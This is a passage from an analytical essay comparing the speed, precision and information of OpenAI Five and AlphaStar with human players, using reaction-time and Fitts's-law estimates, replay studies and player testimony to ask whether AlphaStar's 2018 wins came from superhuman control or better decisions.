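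The thread also links to a post from the time of the showcase. According to its title, the Hex came within the 200-millisecond response time, and one participant in the thread recalled that somebody had counted the frames. A frame count is a better check than an impression, but it is not simple to interpret. If the agent already had its final design, it would have responded to a quarter of events in 167 milliseconds and to another quarter in 267. A single Hex after five frames would then look like a breach of a 200-millisecond limit, even though the average was above 200.

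After watching OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, Irpan (2019) found its reactions more believable than before, like those of a player with very good mechanics, and wondered whether OpenAI had added a fixed delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. The overlap in the final version worked much like that, but it had probably been there since the previous summer, and the two published delays differ by only 17 milliseconds. The improvement must have come mostly from something else, perhaps different heroes or fewer situations in which an instant response stood out.

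### How fast people react

Berner and colleagues compare their agent's reaction time of 217 milliseconds with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds. They could not find reliable data on Dota professionals, and they think 250 milliseconds is probably too low for a real game because it comes from controlled experiments.

Psychologists have distinguished between kinds of reaction since the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared them. The 250-millisecond figure fits a *simple reaction*, in which a person has nothing to decide and gives one known response to one known signal, such as pressing a button when a light comes on.

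A *choice reaction* takes longer than a simple one because the person has to identify which of several signals has appeared and select the matching response. According to Hick's law, the time increases by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely alternatives doubles. The formula is T = a + b × log₂(n), where n is the number of alternatives, a is the time for a simple reaction and b is the time added by each doubling. In classic experiments, b was often around 150 milliseconds. If a is 250 milliseconds, a choice between four alternatives would take about 250 + 150 × 2 = 550 milliseconds. Long practice reduces b considerably, especially when each signal has an obvious response, so 550 milliseconds is a rough upper figure for an expert.

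*Anticipation* means starting to respond before the signal arrives. It can produce apparent reaction times near or even below zero, but the person will sometimes respond to a signal that never comes. Under athletics rules, officials treat a sprinter who starts less than 100 milliseconds after the gun as having guessed, on the assumption that nobody can hear the gun and respond that quickly.

### Was the Hex humanly possible?

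Whether a person could have stopped Axe depends on the kind of reaction required. If a player expects the jump, has a finger on the Hex key and keeps the mouse pointer close to where Axe will land, the reaction is nearly a simple one and takes about 250 milliseconds. OpenAI Five's average was only 33 milliseconds shorter, about one frame of the game, and a person on a good attempt would be faster than the agent on a slow one. A person could therefore manage a single instant Hex.

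A player who does not expect the jump has much more to do. Axe may appear from a part of the map hidden by fog while the player is attacking someone else. The player must then recognise Axe, choose whether to cast Hex, run away or keep attacking, and move the pointer to the new target. If this amounts to a choice between four alternatives, the estimate above gives 550 milliseconds, not counting the time to move the mouse. Even if practice halved the time spent choosing, the player would need 400 milliseconds, almost twice the agent's average.

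OpenAI Five's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds and, according to Berner and colleagues, did not depend on what was happening in the game. A participant in gwern's thread suggested that this was why the agent looked faster than 200 milliseconds. People slow down when something unexpected happens because they first have to make sense of it, but the agent did not slow down. Its advantage was largest in chaotic fights, which spectators were also most likely to watch closely.

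The agent's consistency added to the effect. If a very alert player stopped Axe in 80 per cent of attempts, they would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of doing so five times in a row. An agent that always responds within 267 milliseconds will stop every jump that leaves it that much time, if Hex is available and its network selects it. Irpan objected to this reliability, so a figure for the speed of a single response cannot settle the objection.

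A human could have acted sooner than the agent by anticipating the jump and casting Hex on Axe first, but only if Axe was visible and close enough. If Axe was hidden in fog, the player could not target him, and casting Hex early on someone else would leave it unavailable when Axe arrived. OpenAI Five did not need to risk an early cast because its ordinary reactions were fast enough.

MoonMeander's example of the healing item is less convincing as a case of superhuman reactions, because players get a warning from the courier's approach that they don't get from Axe's jump. A courier takes time to fly to a hero, so a player who sees it coming can prepare to use the item as soon as it arrives. Hand-written rules also controlled the agent's courier, so the network did not time the delivery. A person under attack would still need exceptional timing to use the item within a frame or two.

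A fixed delay of about 200 milliseconds is thus a fair match for a person who is ready and waiting, but too short for a person who is surprised. Raising it to 550 milliseconds would make the agent too slow in situations that a human player expects. A closer match would need a delay that grows with the number of plausible responses and with how unexpected the event is. To set such a delay, OpenAI would have needed measurements of Dota players in real games, and it had found no reliable data even on their simple reaction times.

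## Precision and attention: what a count of actions leaves out

An agent can obey both an action-rate cap and a reaction delay and still do in one command what takes a person several hand movements. These limits control when the agent acts, but not how accurately it aims or how much of the map it takes in at once, and AlphaStar had large advantages over people in both.

### What one action costs a human

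Suppose three of a player's thirty soldiers are badly hurt. To pull them out of a fight, the player has to spot them from the small health bars above the units, move the pointer to the first and click, hold down shift and click the other two, and then right-click on a safe place. A misplaced click selects the wrong soldier. Drawing a box around all three would be quicker, but it would also select the healthy soldiers between them.

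AlphaStar could do all of this in one action. According to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind paper on training agents from recorded games, the agent marks which of its units should act.

*Fitts's law*, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, gives an estimate of what the pointing costs a person. The time to move to a target and select it is

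movement time = a + b × log₂(2D/W),

where D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants that researchers measure for a particular device and group of people. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement, in bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit, and each bit adds b to the time.

MacKenzie (1995), in *Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces*, reports a stylus experiment in which a was 53 milliseconds and b was 148. The table applies those constants to three movements from the rescue, with made-up but plausible sizes.

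| Movement | Distance | Target width | Difficulty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-click on open ground | 400 pixels | 200 pixels | 2 bits | 349 ms |
| Click one soldier in a crowd | 400 pixels | 25 pixels | 5 bits | 793 ms |
| Click another soldier close by | 50 pixels | 25 pixels | 2 bits | 349 ms |

The first two movements cover the same distance and each counts as one action in the game's APM, but the second takes more than twice as long. The whole rescue takes 793 + 349 + 349 + 349 = 1,840 milliseconds, plus the time to notice the injured soldiers. The game counts it as four actions, so a player who did only such rescues, as fast as the formula allows, would have an APM of only about 130. By contrast, Korzekwa points out that about a third of the actions in Serral's ten-second burst at 600 APM came from holding down a key for a few hundred milliseconds.

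The exact times depend heavily on the person and the equipment. MacKenzie lists six studies of the computer mouse in which b ranged from 83 to 430 milliseconds, though some defined difficulty slightly differently. A StarCraft professional is probably much faster than the people in the stylus experiment. The ratio between the times for hard and easy movements looks more stable. In Fitts's original data, which MacKenzie (2018) reprints in *Fitts' Law*, people tapping back and forth between two plates took about 210 milliseconds at 2 bits and 480 at 5 bits, again more than double.

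People also miss. According to MacKenzie, the law assumes that about 4 per cent of attempts land outside the target, with the hits spread around its centre in a bell curve. At that rate, a player would get all four clicks of the rescue right 85 per cent of the time (0.96⁴), and 50 clicks in a row only 13 per cent of the time. People miss small targets more often. In the stylus experiment, they missed 7 to 10 per cent of the narrowest targets and at most 2.5 per cent of the widest.

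AlphaStar's commands always reached the units and places it had chosen. Some of its choices looked like misclicks, and Vinyals suggested in the January 2019 Q&A that it may have picked these up from human replays. Because these were errors of choice, further training could remove them if they made it lose games. Human players also misclick because their hands are imprecise, which practice can reduce but never eliminate.

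### What it costs to look

Fitts's law applies once a player knows where to click. Finding the right place also takes time, because the player can see only one part of the map in detail at once. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, analysed games by 3,360 StarCraft II players, from beginners to professionals. They found that players repeated a cycle of moving the screen to a new place, looking at it and acting there one or more times. These cycles filled about 87 per cent of playing time.

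Each cycle begins with a delay between arriving at a place and doing something there. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, a study of how well StarCraft skill survives changes to the game, calls this the "looking-doing latency" and describes it as a robust predictor of skill. A player defending two bases at once faces this delay at every switch between them. The APM figures that people used to compare AlphaStar with professionals don't count any of this looking around.

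### The raw interface

*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes three ways a program can connect to StarCraft II. It can receive a rendered picture like the one a person sees, a set of simplified map layers, or, through the *raw interface*, a list of units with their properties. With the picture or the layers, a program can give only the commands available to a person, but the raw interface lets it select any group of its units anywhere on the map.

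DeepMind started with feature layers, which Vinyals and colleagues describe in their 2017 paper on PySC2. The agent sees one screen-sized area in detail and selects several units by giving two corners of a rectangle, much as a person drags a box. They argued that StarCraft was designed for this kind of control, and that commanding every unit separately would require an unrealistic rate of actions. They also tried playing through the layers themselves, and found that a 64 by 64 grid was enough for a person to select and control small units individually.

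In the December 2018 matches, AlphaStar used the raw interface, so it had no camera to move and only the fog of war limited what it could see. Vinyals said in January 2019 that DeepMind had relaxed the restrictions on the agent's view mostly to save computation.

The list gives exact values for each unit's position, health, shields and energy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it also includes facts a person has to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades, the time until a unit can attack again, and units that stand behind others on the screen.

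Knowing exact health and damage values helps in a fight. Suppose an enemy has 60 health left and twelve soldiers are in range, each dealing 13 damage per shot. Five shots will kill it, so an agent that knows these numbers can assign five soldiers to this enemy and the other seven to the next one. A person sees a partly empty health bar and will often order all twelve to shoot the same enemy, wasting seven shots.

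Mathieu and colleagues defend the raw interface as fair as possible because it contains no significantly different information from the interface people use. That is roughly true if a player has unlimited time to click on each unit and read its health, but nobody can do this for forty units in a five-second battle.

Cloaked units raise the same problem. A cloaked unit is invisible except for a faint shimmer, and an opponent cannot target it without a special detector. Vinyals said that AlphaStar at first received no sign of the shimmer, but that DeepMind later added a flag that marks the location of any cloaked unit. The flag reveals that the opponent has built one and where it is heading, though it doesn't let the agent target the unit. People get this warning only if they are looking at the right part of the map and paying close attention.

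DeepMind argued that AlphaStar focused its attention in a human way even without a camera, because it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals TLO and MaNa. This is weak evidence, because the figure describes where the agent acted, and an agent can act in one place while receiving full information about all the others. A professional who switches 30 times a minute sees almost nothing of the rest of the map between switches.

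### The camera interface

After the December matches, DeepMind built a *camera interface*, which shows the agent full detail only for one screen-sized part of the map that the agent chooses. In the version that played on the European ladder in the summer of 2019, the camera covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. Vinyals and colleagues report that for enemy units in sight but outside the rectangle, AlphaStar received only the position, the owner and a label showing, for example, whether the entry was an old sighting. Cloaked units appeared in AlphaStar's list of units only when inside the rectangle.

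This was still the raw interface with some information removed. The table compares it with the December version and a human player, for units that the fog does not hide.

| | Human player | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy units outside the current view | Dots on the overview map | Full details | Position, owner and a label |
| Selecting units | Clicks, boxes and saved groups | Any group, anywhere | Any group, anywhere |
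| Aiming at a place on the screen | Fine, with occasional slips | By coordinates, no slips | Coarse grid, no slips |
| Aiming at a place off the screen | Rough, on the overview map | By coordinates, no slips | The same grid, no slips |

The grid in the last column had 256 by 256 points and covered the whole map. Vinyals and colleagues say that it made AlphaStar less accurate than people within the camera's view and more accurate outside it. Suppose the map is 256 game units across, so that the points are one unit apart. The camera's view, which is 32 by 20 units, then contains 640 points. On a monitor 1,920 pixels wide, they would be 60 pixels apart, and a person can aim much more finely than that. But if the overview map is about 250 pixels wide, neighbouring points are only about a pixel apart on it, and no one can hit a chosen pixel every time.

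The coarse grid affected only commands that targeted a location. To attack an enemy on the screen, AlphaStar specified the unit directly, so it never targeted the wrong one, even in a dense crowd.

The camera also hid less about AlphaStar's own units than a person's screen would. Vinyals and colleagues describe missing details only for enemy units, so the agent apparently still knew the exact health of each of its own units anywhere on the map. Without moving the camera, it could notice that a worker in a distant base had lost a little health and order that worker to run. A person might see a warning on the overview map, but would normally have to move the camera there to check.

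Vinyals and colleagues concede that AlphaStar could select units more flexibly than people can, but say it did not seem to exploit this. They attribute this to its training on human games, which contain only selections that people made. Such training would make inhuman selections rare, but the agent could still make one if the benefit outweighed the penalty for departing from human play.

The evidence that AlphaStar's play was restrained is a statement by TLO, who helped design the restrictions. He found its control excellent and precise but not superhuman, and noticed that it now missed things when attacked in several places at once. This supports the claim that the camera divided its attention, but is weaker evidence about how AlphaStar selected units, which TLO did not mention. In ladder replays that players believed were AlphaStar's, Korzekwa found that it never used saved groups of units,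 which was one of the clues to its identity. Strong human players rely on these groups because they cannot quickly select scattered units, but AlphaStar could.

### How much did the camera matter?

DeepMind first tested the camera by training two new agents, one with the December interface and one with the camera, against the existing league of AlphaStar agents. It reported that the camera agent was almost as strong as the other and reached a rating above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, higher than DeepMind's estimates for TLO and MaNa. DeepMind cited this result as part of its case that AlphaStar had won in December through better decisions.

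Both agents aimed perfectly and knew the exact health of the units they could see, so their similar ratings do not measure how much this precision helped. The ratings also came from games against other AlphaStar agents, which may not have attacked the way a person would.

On 24 January 2019, MaNa won a live exhibition game against a prototype of AlphaStar that used the camera interface and had trained for seven days. MaNa repeatedly flew a transport carrying strong ground units into AlphaStar's base and out again. AlphaStar marched its whole army home each time, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could beat it. MaNa also copied AlphaStar by building more workers than human players usually do, and thought this had worked well.

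Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss:

- **The camera.** The prototype seemed worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It also had to remember what was happening off the screen.
- **Too little training.** The prototype had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO. Those agents lost 94 per cent of their training games against the ones that later beat MaNa.
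- **A flaw that was there all along.** MaNa may have found a weakness that the December agents shared. The ladder version later made similar blunders, such as sticking with tactics that were not working.

Korzekwa thinks the first two were the main causes. David Silver, speaking for DeepMind, said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, the different training opponents or something else.

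The training explanation is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's own ratings. If the prototype was the camera agent on the leaderboard, which had also trained for about a week, it was already rated at least as highly as the agents that had beaten MaNa 5–0. In that case, either it was strong enough to win, or the ratings were a poor guide to how well an agent would do against a person. If the ratings were a poor guide, that would also undermine DeepMind's argument that the camera made little difference, because that argument relies on the same ratings.

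One spectator doubted that the camera was the cause, because AlphaStar's army responded every time the transport appeared. The agent evidently detected the attack but responded badly. This is a good argument against the idea that it failed because it couldn't see the attack, but having to keep track of two places could still have made its responses worse.

MaNa had changed too. He said his biggest problem in December was not knowing what to expect, which made him too defensive. By January he had played five games against AlphaStar and studied replays, so he might have beaten even the December agents. A single game is not enough to separate these explanations. The *Nature* paper later made the first controlled comparison of the two interfaces and found that the camera made the agent weaker.

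### Ways to make an agent clumsier

People following the January matches suggested several ways to make AlphaStar's clicks about as imprecise as a human's. The simplest is to add a random error to the position of each click. If people miss 4 per cent of the time, as Fitts assumed, an error with a standard deviation of about 6 pixels would make the agent miss a soldier 25 pixels wide about as often as a person does, while it would almost never miss a large patch of open ground. The agent would then have an incentive, as people do, to avoid plans that depend on picking single units out of a crowd.

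With a fixed error, however, the agent would be as accurate when it makes ten clicks in a second as when it makes one. Another participant therefore proposed an error that grows with speed, so that a click 100 milliseconds after the last one would land almost anywhere nearby, and a click after ten seconds would be perfectly accurate.

Fitts's law can supply the numbers for this when solved for the width, W = 2D / 2^((T − a)/b), where T is the time the agent takes and W is now the width within which 96 per cent of its clicks will land. With the stylus constants, a movement of 400 pixels in 793 milliseconds lands within a width of 25 pixels. The same movement in 349 milliseconds lands within 200 pixels, and the agent would hit a 25-pixel soldier only about one time in five. To hit such soldiers reliably, each 400 pixels from the last, an agent could make about six clicks in five seconds, compared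 with the 22 actions that the ladder cap allowed.

This comes closest to the trade-off people face, but the constants would have to come from measurements of professional players. Fitts's experiments also used stationary targets with nothing next to them, while soldiers in a battle move and crowd together. And the formula describes one movement to one target, so there is no obvious way to apply it to a command that selects twelve scattered units at once.

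A simulated mouse would solve that last problem. To do anything, the agent would have to move a pointer around the screen, click, drag boxes and press keys. Selecting twelve scattered soldiers would then take many steps, as it does for a person. One participant wanted a physical robot to work the mouse, but software can impose the same steps without one. However, the agent has to learn much longer sequences of smaller actions. A simulated mouse also needs limits on its speed and accuracy, since otherwise the agent could move the pointer across the screen instantly and hit an exact pixel.

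One critic preferred to leave AlphaStar's aim alone and lower its action cap further, reasoning that speed and accuracy multiply each other, so lower speed can offset higher accuracy. A lower cap is much easier to build, but it would slow the agent just as much in tasks where accuracy hardly matters, such as ordering new workers. Each remaining action could also still rescue any number of injured soldiers.

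All of these proposals restrict what the agent does but still give it perfect information about what it sees. Playing from pixels would address that. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues planned to release an interface that showed agents the rendered picture, partly to allow closer comparisons with human play. When asked in January 2019 whether DeepMind would train AlphaStar with pixels and a mouse, Vinyals said there were no current plans to do so.

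An agent that played from pixels would have to estimate health from the bars, as people do, and might confuse units that overlap. It could still aim perfectly unless the precision of its actions was also limited. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, while a network can process every part of the picture at full resolution. The agent could therefore notice a shimmer in one corner of the screen while controlling a battle in another, when a human player would be looking at the battle.

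## Whether AlphaStar won its 2018 matches by superhuman control

In December 2018, AlphaStar had a loose limit on short bursts of actions, could react in about a tenth of a second and never missed what it aimed at. DeepMind and its critics disagreed about whether it won because of these advantages.

DeepMind attributed the 10–0 result to better decisions, both in overall strategy and in handling units. It ruled out a higher click rate, faster reactions and the raw interface as explanations. Critics replied that superhuman speed and precision had made the matches unfair, Scientific American reported. According to Boing Boing, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in a widely shared critique that DeepMind had failed to keep AlphaStar within human physical limits and probably knew it, and blamed the agent's speed on clicking habits copied from human players.

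The critics' argument has three premises:

1. In fights, AlphaStar issued commands faster than people do.
2. Nearly all of those commands were useful, and they went exactly where AlphaStar intended.
3. This control decided the games.

The replays can largely settle the first two, which are about what AlphaStar did. The third is about what would have happened if AlphaStar had played under human physical limits, and no replay can show that directly.

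### The ten games

In all ten games, both sides played Protoss on a map called Catalyst. Protoss was not TLO's usual race, although DeepMind rated him at Grandmaster level with it. He told Synced (2019) that he hoped for a rematch with his strongest race. MaNa was a harder opponent. DeepMind counted him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players and trained its agents for another week to prepare for him.

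Each game was against a different agent with its own favourite units and plans. Young (2019), in *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, objected that this kept the human player from spotting an opponent's habits in one game and exploiting them in the next, a person's usual advantage in a series. A reader replied that the agents learned nothing between games either, and that professionals also bring several plans to a match. In a column for The Escapist, Young also disputed DeepMind's statement that the matches had no game restrictions, pointing out that AlphaStar could play only one of the three races.

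Observers disagreed about how good AlphaStar's decisions were. TLO said it had shown him strategies he had never thought of, and MaNa told Synced that everything it did was proper and calculated. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, listed several choices that professionals would question. AlphaStar built more workers than its bases could use efficiently, and it attacked uphill into defended positions. One agent built a very large number of Disruptors and damaged its own army with their explosions. The report compared some of AlphaStar's flanking and unit control to that of bots with inhumanly high APM.

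### What the APM chart showed

DeepMind's main evidence about click rate was a chart of actions per minute in these matches, with averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Taken at face value, the chart shows TLO acting almost two and a half times as fast as the agents that beat him 5–0.

But rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated TLO's figure, as DeepMind acknowledged in its clarification of 29 January 2019. Korzekwa notes that a suitably configured computer can repeat a key more than 100 times a second, so one finger can produce over 6,000 actions a minute. Korzekwa also added as many pointless clicks as possible to a game against StarCraft's built-in AI. This raised Korzekwa's APM from 50 to 130, and the game went about as well as usual.

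That leaves MaNa as the useful comparison. AlphaStar's average action rate was 29 per cent below his, but Irpan noticed that it reached very high rates more often. TLO's phantom actions made this hard to see. One viewer complained that a graph in DeepMind's broadcast had merged the two professionals' figures, so AlphaStar's bursts looked ordinary beside TLO's.

In the clarification, DeepMind also conceded that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players', but it left its conclusion about click rate unchanged further down the same page. The averages can't support that conclusion, because an agent that does little while building its base can have a low average and still fight at any speed its cap allows.

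### How fast AlphaStar fought

During the broadcast, viewers saw the game's actions-per-minute counter reach 900 and even 1,500 for AlphaStar, according to Irpan. This did not break the cap of 600, because the game can count one agent action as three. But the counter would show the same number for a person who did the same things.

At 1,500 actions per minute, the counter adds 125 points in five seconds. AlphaStar could reach that with about 42 actions if each one selected some units and ordered them to attack a target. A person would need three inputs for each of those actions: a click to select the units, a press of the attack key and a click on the target. That comes to about 125 inputs in five seconds, or 25 a second. AlphaStar could therefore obey DeepMind's rule and still play in a way that no person could.

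Korzekwa made a more systematic comparison in September 2019, using replay files, which list every command in a game. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. Over the fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and MaNa reached 615. These averages are lower than those in DeepMind's chart, probably because the counting tools differ, but the ratio between the two players is about the same.

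On these numbers AlphaStar looks slower than MaNa in every way. But AlphaStar was fastest near the end of the game, in the battle that probably won it the game, while MaNa was fastest early on, when he was idly switching between groups.

Korzekwa therefore measured how fast professionals act during combat. Users of a StarCraft forum suggested exceptionally fast players, and Korzekwa found 51 tournament replays that included them. Korzekwa analysed 15 of these, leaving out some that no longer opened and others that repeated players, maps or combinations of races. For each player, Korzekwa recorded the three highest five-second peaks, noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time, and then added two to four more five-second stretches of combat. Korzekwa analysed the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa in the same way.

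The table gives the results, with each rate also converted into a number of actions in five seconds.

| | APM over five seconds | Actions in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Level that no professional clearly exceeded in combat | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 | 18 |
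| Lowest combat peak in any of AlphaStar's wins over MaNa | Just under 500 | 41 |

A few human combat peaks were higher than the figure in the third row, but in all of them the player seemed to be making empty clicks or ordering new units while fighting. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and six times it sustained more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds.

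The last row is presumably the second game, which had a peak of 495. If so, AlphaStar fought faster in its other four wins than in the game Korzekwa chose for a detailed comparison.

### How far to trust the replay study

Korzekwa lists several possible sources of error. The forum users may have missed some of the fastest players. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye whether someone was mainly fighting. The replay tool placed events a few seconds away from when they happened, which matters when each measurement lasts only five seconds. The tool also left out some actions, and Korzekwa did not check exactly which ones. The five-second length was a convention in the StarCraft community.

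Most of these errors would not create a false lead for AlphaStar. Looking for unusually fast people would, if anything, raise the human figures. Mislabelled stretches would mix some building into the combat figures and some combat into the building figures, making the two human ranges look more alike than they are.

The choice of games may be a bigger problem, because the 15 replays covered a variety of races, while AlphaStar and MaNa both played Protoss. Some Protoss units reward rapid control more than most units do, so professionals may act faster in fights in all-Protoss games than in Korzekwa's sample. Comparing AlphaStar's fights only with human fights in all-Protoss games would remove this doubt.

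Pietikäinen compared AlphaStar with Serral instead. In Young's summary, Serral was 50 per cent faster than the next-fastest professional, and AlphaStar's bursts in fights contained two or three times as many effective actions as Serral's. Korzekwa's figures suggest a smaller gap, since 500 APM is between 1.4 and 2.5 times the usual human combat peak. Those figures and DeepMind's clarification still make the first premise very likely true.

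### Whether the commands were useful and exact

AlphaStar's commands were exact because it specified which units to command and could not click on the wrong one. It is harder to establish whether nearly all its commands in fights were useful. Korzekwa read the command lists and found no empty clicking or switching between groups in AlphaStar's bursts.

The battle at the end of the second game shows how AlphaStar used its actions. It moved its army into MaNa's base, keeping the units close together and away from spots where they would be vulnerable. It concentrated its fire on MaNa's weakest units first and used flying units to lift others off the ground, which disabled them. Once most of MaNa's army was gone, it redirected some units to attack his workers. It also sent a few commands to its own base during the battle to keep production going.

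This fits with Vinyals's remark that AlphaStar made many redundant clicks over a whole game, if most of them came in quiet periods. But a list of commands can't show that each one helped. An order that moves a Stalker slightly to the left might save it, or might be a useless habit copied from human players. Being certain would require rerunning the fight many times with individual commands removed. Korzekwa's reading is good evidence that AlphaStar's bursts contained much less waste than human ones, but weaker evidence that they contained almost none.

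Exact commands could also be bad ones. AlphaStar's Disruptors went where it sent them, and some of them blew up its own army.

### Stalkers against Immortals

The critics' best example is the fourth game against MaNa. AlphaStar had built a large army of Stalkers, early Protoss units that shoot from a distance and can learn Blink, which teleports them a short way. MaNa had built Immortals, slower and tougher units that players use specifically to beat Stalkers. A human player would normally have expected Stalkers to lose to an army like MaNa's and would have switched to other units.

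AlphaStar kept its Stalkers and attacked with three groups from different directions. Irpan describes the groups repeatedly striking and withdrawing until no Immortals were left. The fighting covered about three screens' width of the map, and viewers saw the counter reach 1,500 during it.

A simple model shows how Blink can change the result of a fight like this. Suppose ten Stalkers face an enemy that does enough damage to kill one of them every two seconds. If the player does nothing, ten Stalkers shoot for the first two seconds, nine for the next two, and so on. Over 20 seconds they provide 2 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 110 Stalker-seconds of shooting. If each Stalker instead teleports to the back just before it would die and keeps shooting from there, all ten shoot for the full 20 seconds. That makes 200 Stalker-seconds, so the same army does about 80 per cent more damage.

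In a real fight, a Stalker that has just teleported may be out of range for a moment, and it must wait before using Blink again. So 80 per cent is closer to an upper limit than a typical gain, but even half that gain could turn a losing fight into a winning one.

The model also suggests that clicking speed was only part of AlphaStar's advantage. Ten rescues in 20 seconds, or one every two seconds, is not especially fast. The hard part for a person is noticing which Stalker is about to die and picking it out of a moving crowd in time. Good players manage this for one group, but with three groups on different parts of the map, they would also have to keep moving the screen, and would lose Stalkers in two places while rescuing them in the third.

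Some viewers made the same point. One thought that AlphaStar had beaten MaNa by acting everywhere at once, and that it had not been inhumanly fast. Another said that MaNa could have given Blink orders to ten groups just as quickly, but could never have selected those groups from a crowd of units so precisely. Critics who focused on the 1,500 figure were right that no human could have fought that battle, but if these viewers are correct, that figure was not the reason.

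### What the players said

In the public Q&A in January 2019, someone asked the two professionals whether AlphaStar had won through decision making or mechanics, the players' word for speed and accuracy of control. MaNa answered that "its mechanics were the reason for victory". He said that AlphaStar had come out ahead whenever the two sides had similar numbers of units, and that the games had involved few crucial decisions. He thought AlphaStar's worst habit was that it kept relying on basic units when it could have moved on to more advanced ones.

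MaNa's account is the most direct testimony on the third premise, because he was in the best position to feel the difference. A beaten player has some motive to blame his opponent's control, but MaNa also praised AlphaStar's advanced moves and very human style in DeepMind's announcement. That praise is compatible with his account, because an agent can play sensibly throughout and still owe its wins to how it fights battles. Synced describes such a game, in which the two sides had almost equal resources until AlphaStar pulled ahead by controlling its Stalkers better.

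Control doesn't fully explain MaNa's five losses. He also blamed his lack of information about the agents. One participant in the Q&A thought MaNa would probably have won the first game if he had not made a mistake. Another described the fifth game as a well-planned trick, in which AlphaStar put a building inside MaNa's base and prepared an attack from other buildings nearby while his soldiers destroyed the first one. This participant called the strategy new, and MaNa seemed surprised by it.

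There is much less evidence about TLO's five losses. Korzekwa's study covers only the games against MaNa. TLO thought AlphaStar's spikes in APM might still be a problem, but that it was too early to tell. He pointed out that the agent had a fixed allowance of actions, so using them all in one fight might leave it vulnerable elsewhere. He also said that AlphaStar had played in ways he had never seen, and that his inexperience in all-Protoss games was evident. A Zerg professional playing his second-best race against an unknown opponent might lose 5–0 to a very good player without superhuman control.

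Spectators mostly agreed with MaNa. In an informal survey of friends and colleagues early in 2019, Korzekwa received 20 usable answers, and everyone thought that AlphaStar's control in combat had been an important factor. They rated its peak APM and its ability to play without moving a camera as the most important of 12 possible factors. The respondents rated their own knowledge of StarCraft II at an average of 4.6 out of 10, so the survey is better evidence of public opinion than of why AlphaStar won.

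### The case for better decisions

DeepMind's defenders could point out that earlier bots issued far more commands per minute than AlphaStar and still lost to good players. Irpan adds that before AlphaStar, nobody knew whether a program could beat professionals at any speed.

The bots had superhuman control but no good strategy, and they lost, which disproves the idea that AlphaStar won by speed alone. Most critics, however, were making the more modest claim that AlphaStar would have lost to MaNa without its superhuman control. The bots' losses don't settle that question, because AlphaStar had both the control and a good strategy. To settle it, DeepMind would have needed an agent with AlphaStar's strategy and human control, which it did not have in December 2018.

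Irpan also argues that good control consists largely of decisions. An agent has to judge within moments whether to attack or retreat, based on which units are nearby, who has the better position and where the rest of the enemy's units might be. Irpan was impressed by how well AlphaStar did this with its three groups of Stalkers.

In the forum discussion below *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one participant said that AlphaStar could predict the outcome of a battle almost perfectly, while TLO and MaNa misjudged their chances several times and lost their armies. Another disagreed, arguing that AlphaStar attacked with the weaker army because it could rely on its superior control. If two equally skilled people took over one of these fights from the replay, this participant wrote, the one with the better army would usually win.

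AlphaStar may have won through both superhuman control and good judgement. Sending Stalkers against Immortals is a good decision for a player who can rescue each Stalker at the last moment, but a blunder for anyone else. AlphaStar's judgement was excellent, but much of it consisted of having learned which fights its advantage in control would let it win. The credit therefore probably can't be divided between the two.

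The forum participant gave no figures, but the idea could be turned into an experiment. Researchers could load each game just before AlphaStar's decisive battle and ask pairs of equally strong professionals to play on, swapping sides after each attempt. If the professionals playing AlphaStar's side usually won, its earlier decisions had already won the game. If they usually lost, AlphaStar won because of its control in the battle. Most players would expect them to lose from AlphaStar's position in the fourth game against MaNa.

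A former StarCraft coach who had ranked as a Grandmaster defended AlphaStar on different grounds in a comment below the LessWrong version of Korzekwa's article. The coach argued that players are limited by how fast they think, not how fast they move their hands. People can click on known places quickly enough to control units one by one, as MaNa's idle bursts show, but they slow down in fights because they have to work out what to do. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would easily beat a person at speed chess because it finds better moves faster, not because it moves the pieces faster. On this view, AlphaStar's bursts were a form of fast thinking, and the whole argument about APM was a mistake.

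The coach is probably right that thinking time explains part of the drop from 600 APM outside combat to 350 or less within it, but aiming explains part of it too. MaNa's idle bursts needed only a few familiar keys, while a rescue requires a precise click on a small moving target. Giving a professional the exact list of commands from one of AlphaStar's bursts and letting them rehearse it could separate the two causes. With the thinking already done, any remaining difference in speed would come from the hands and eyes. Another commenter thought that the difference would be large for the fight between Stalkers and Immortals, and that even a robot that had to look at a screen and select units with control groups would probably have failed to copy AlphaStar's play.

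Even if fast thinking explains most of the difference, that only partly supports DeepMind's conclusion. DeepMind had contrasted better decisions with a higher click rate, which readers would have taken to mean that AlphaStar had better plans. Choosing 40 correct small moves in five seconds is a real achievement, but it differs from making better plans, and several commenters noted that it makes planning less necessary. StarCraft's designers balanced the units for human control, so a player with much better control can ignore the usual rules about which army beats which.

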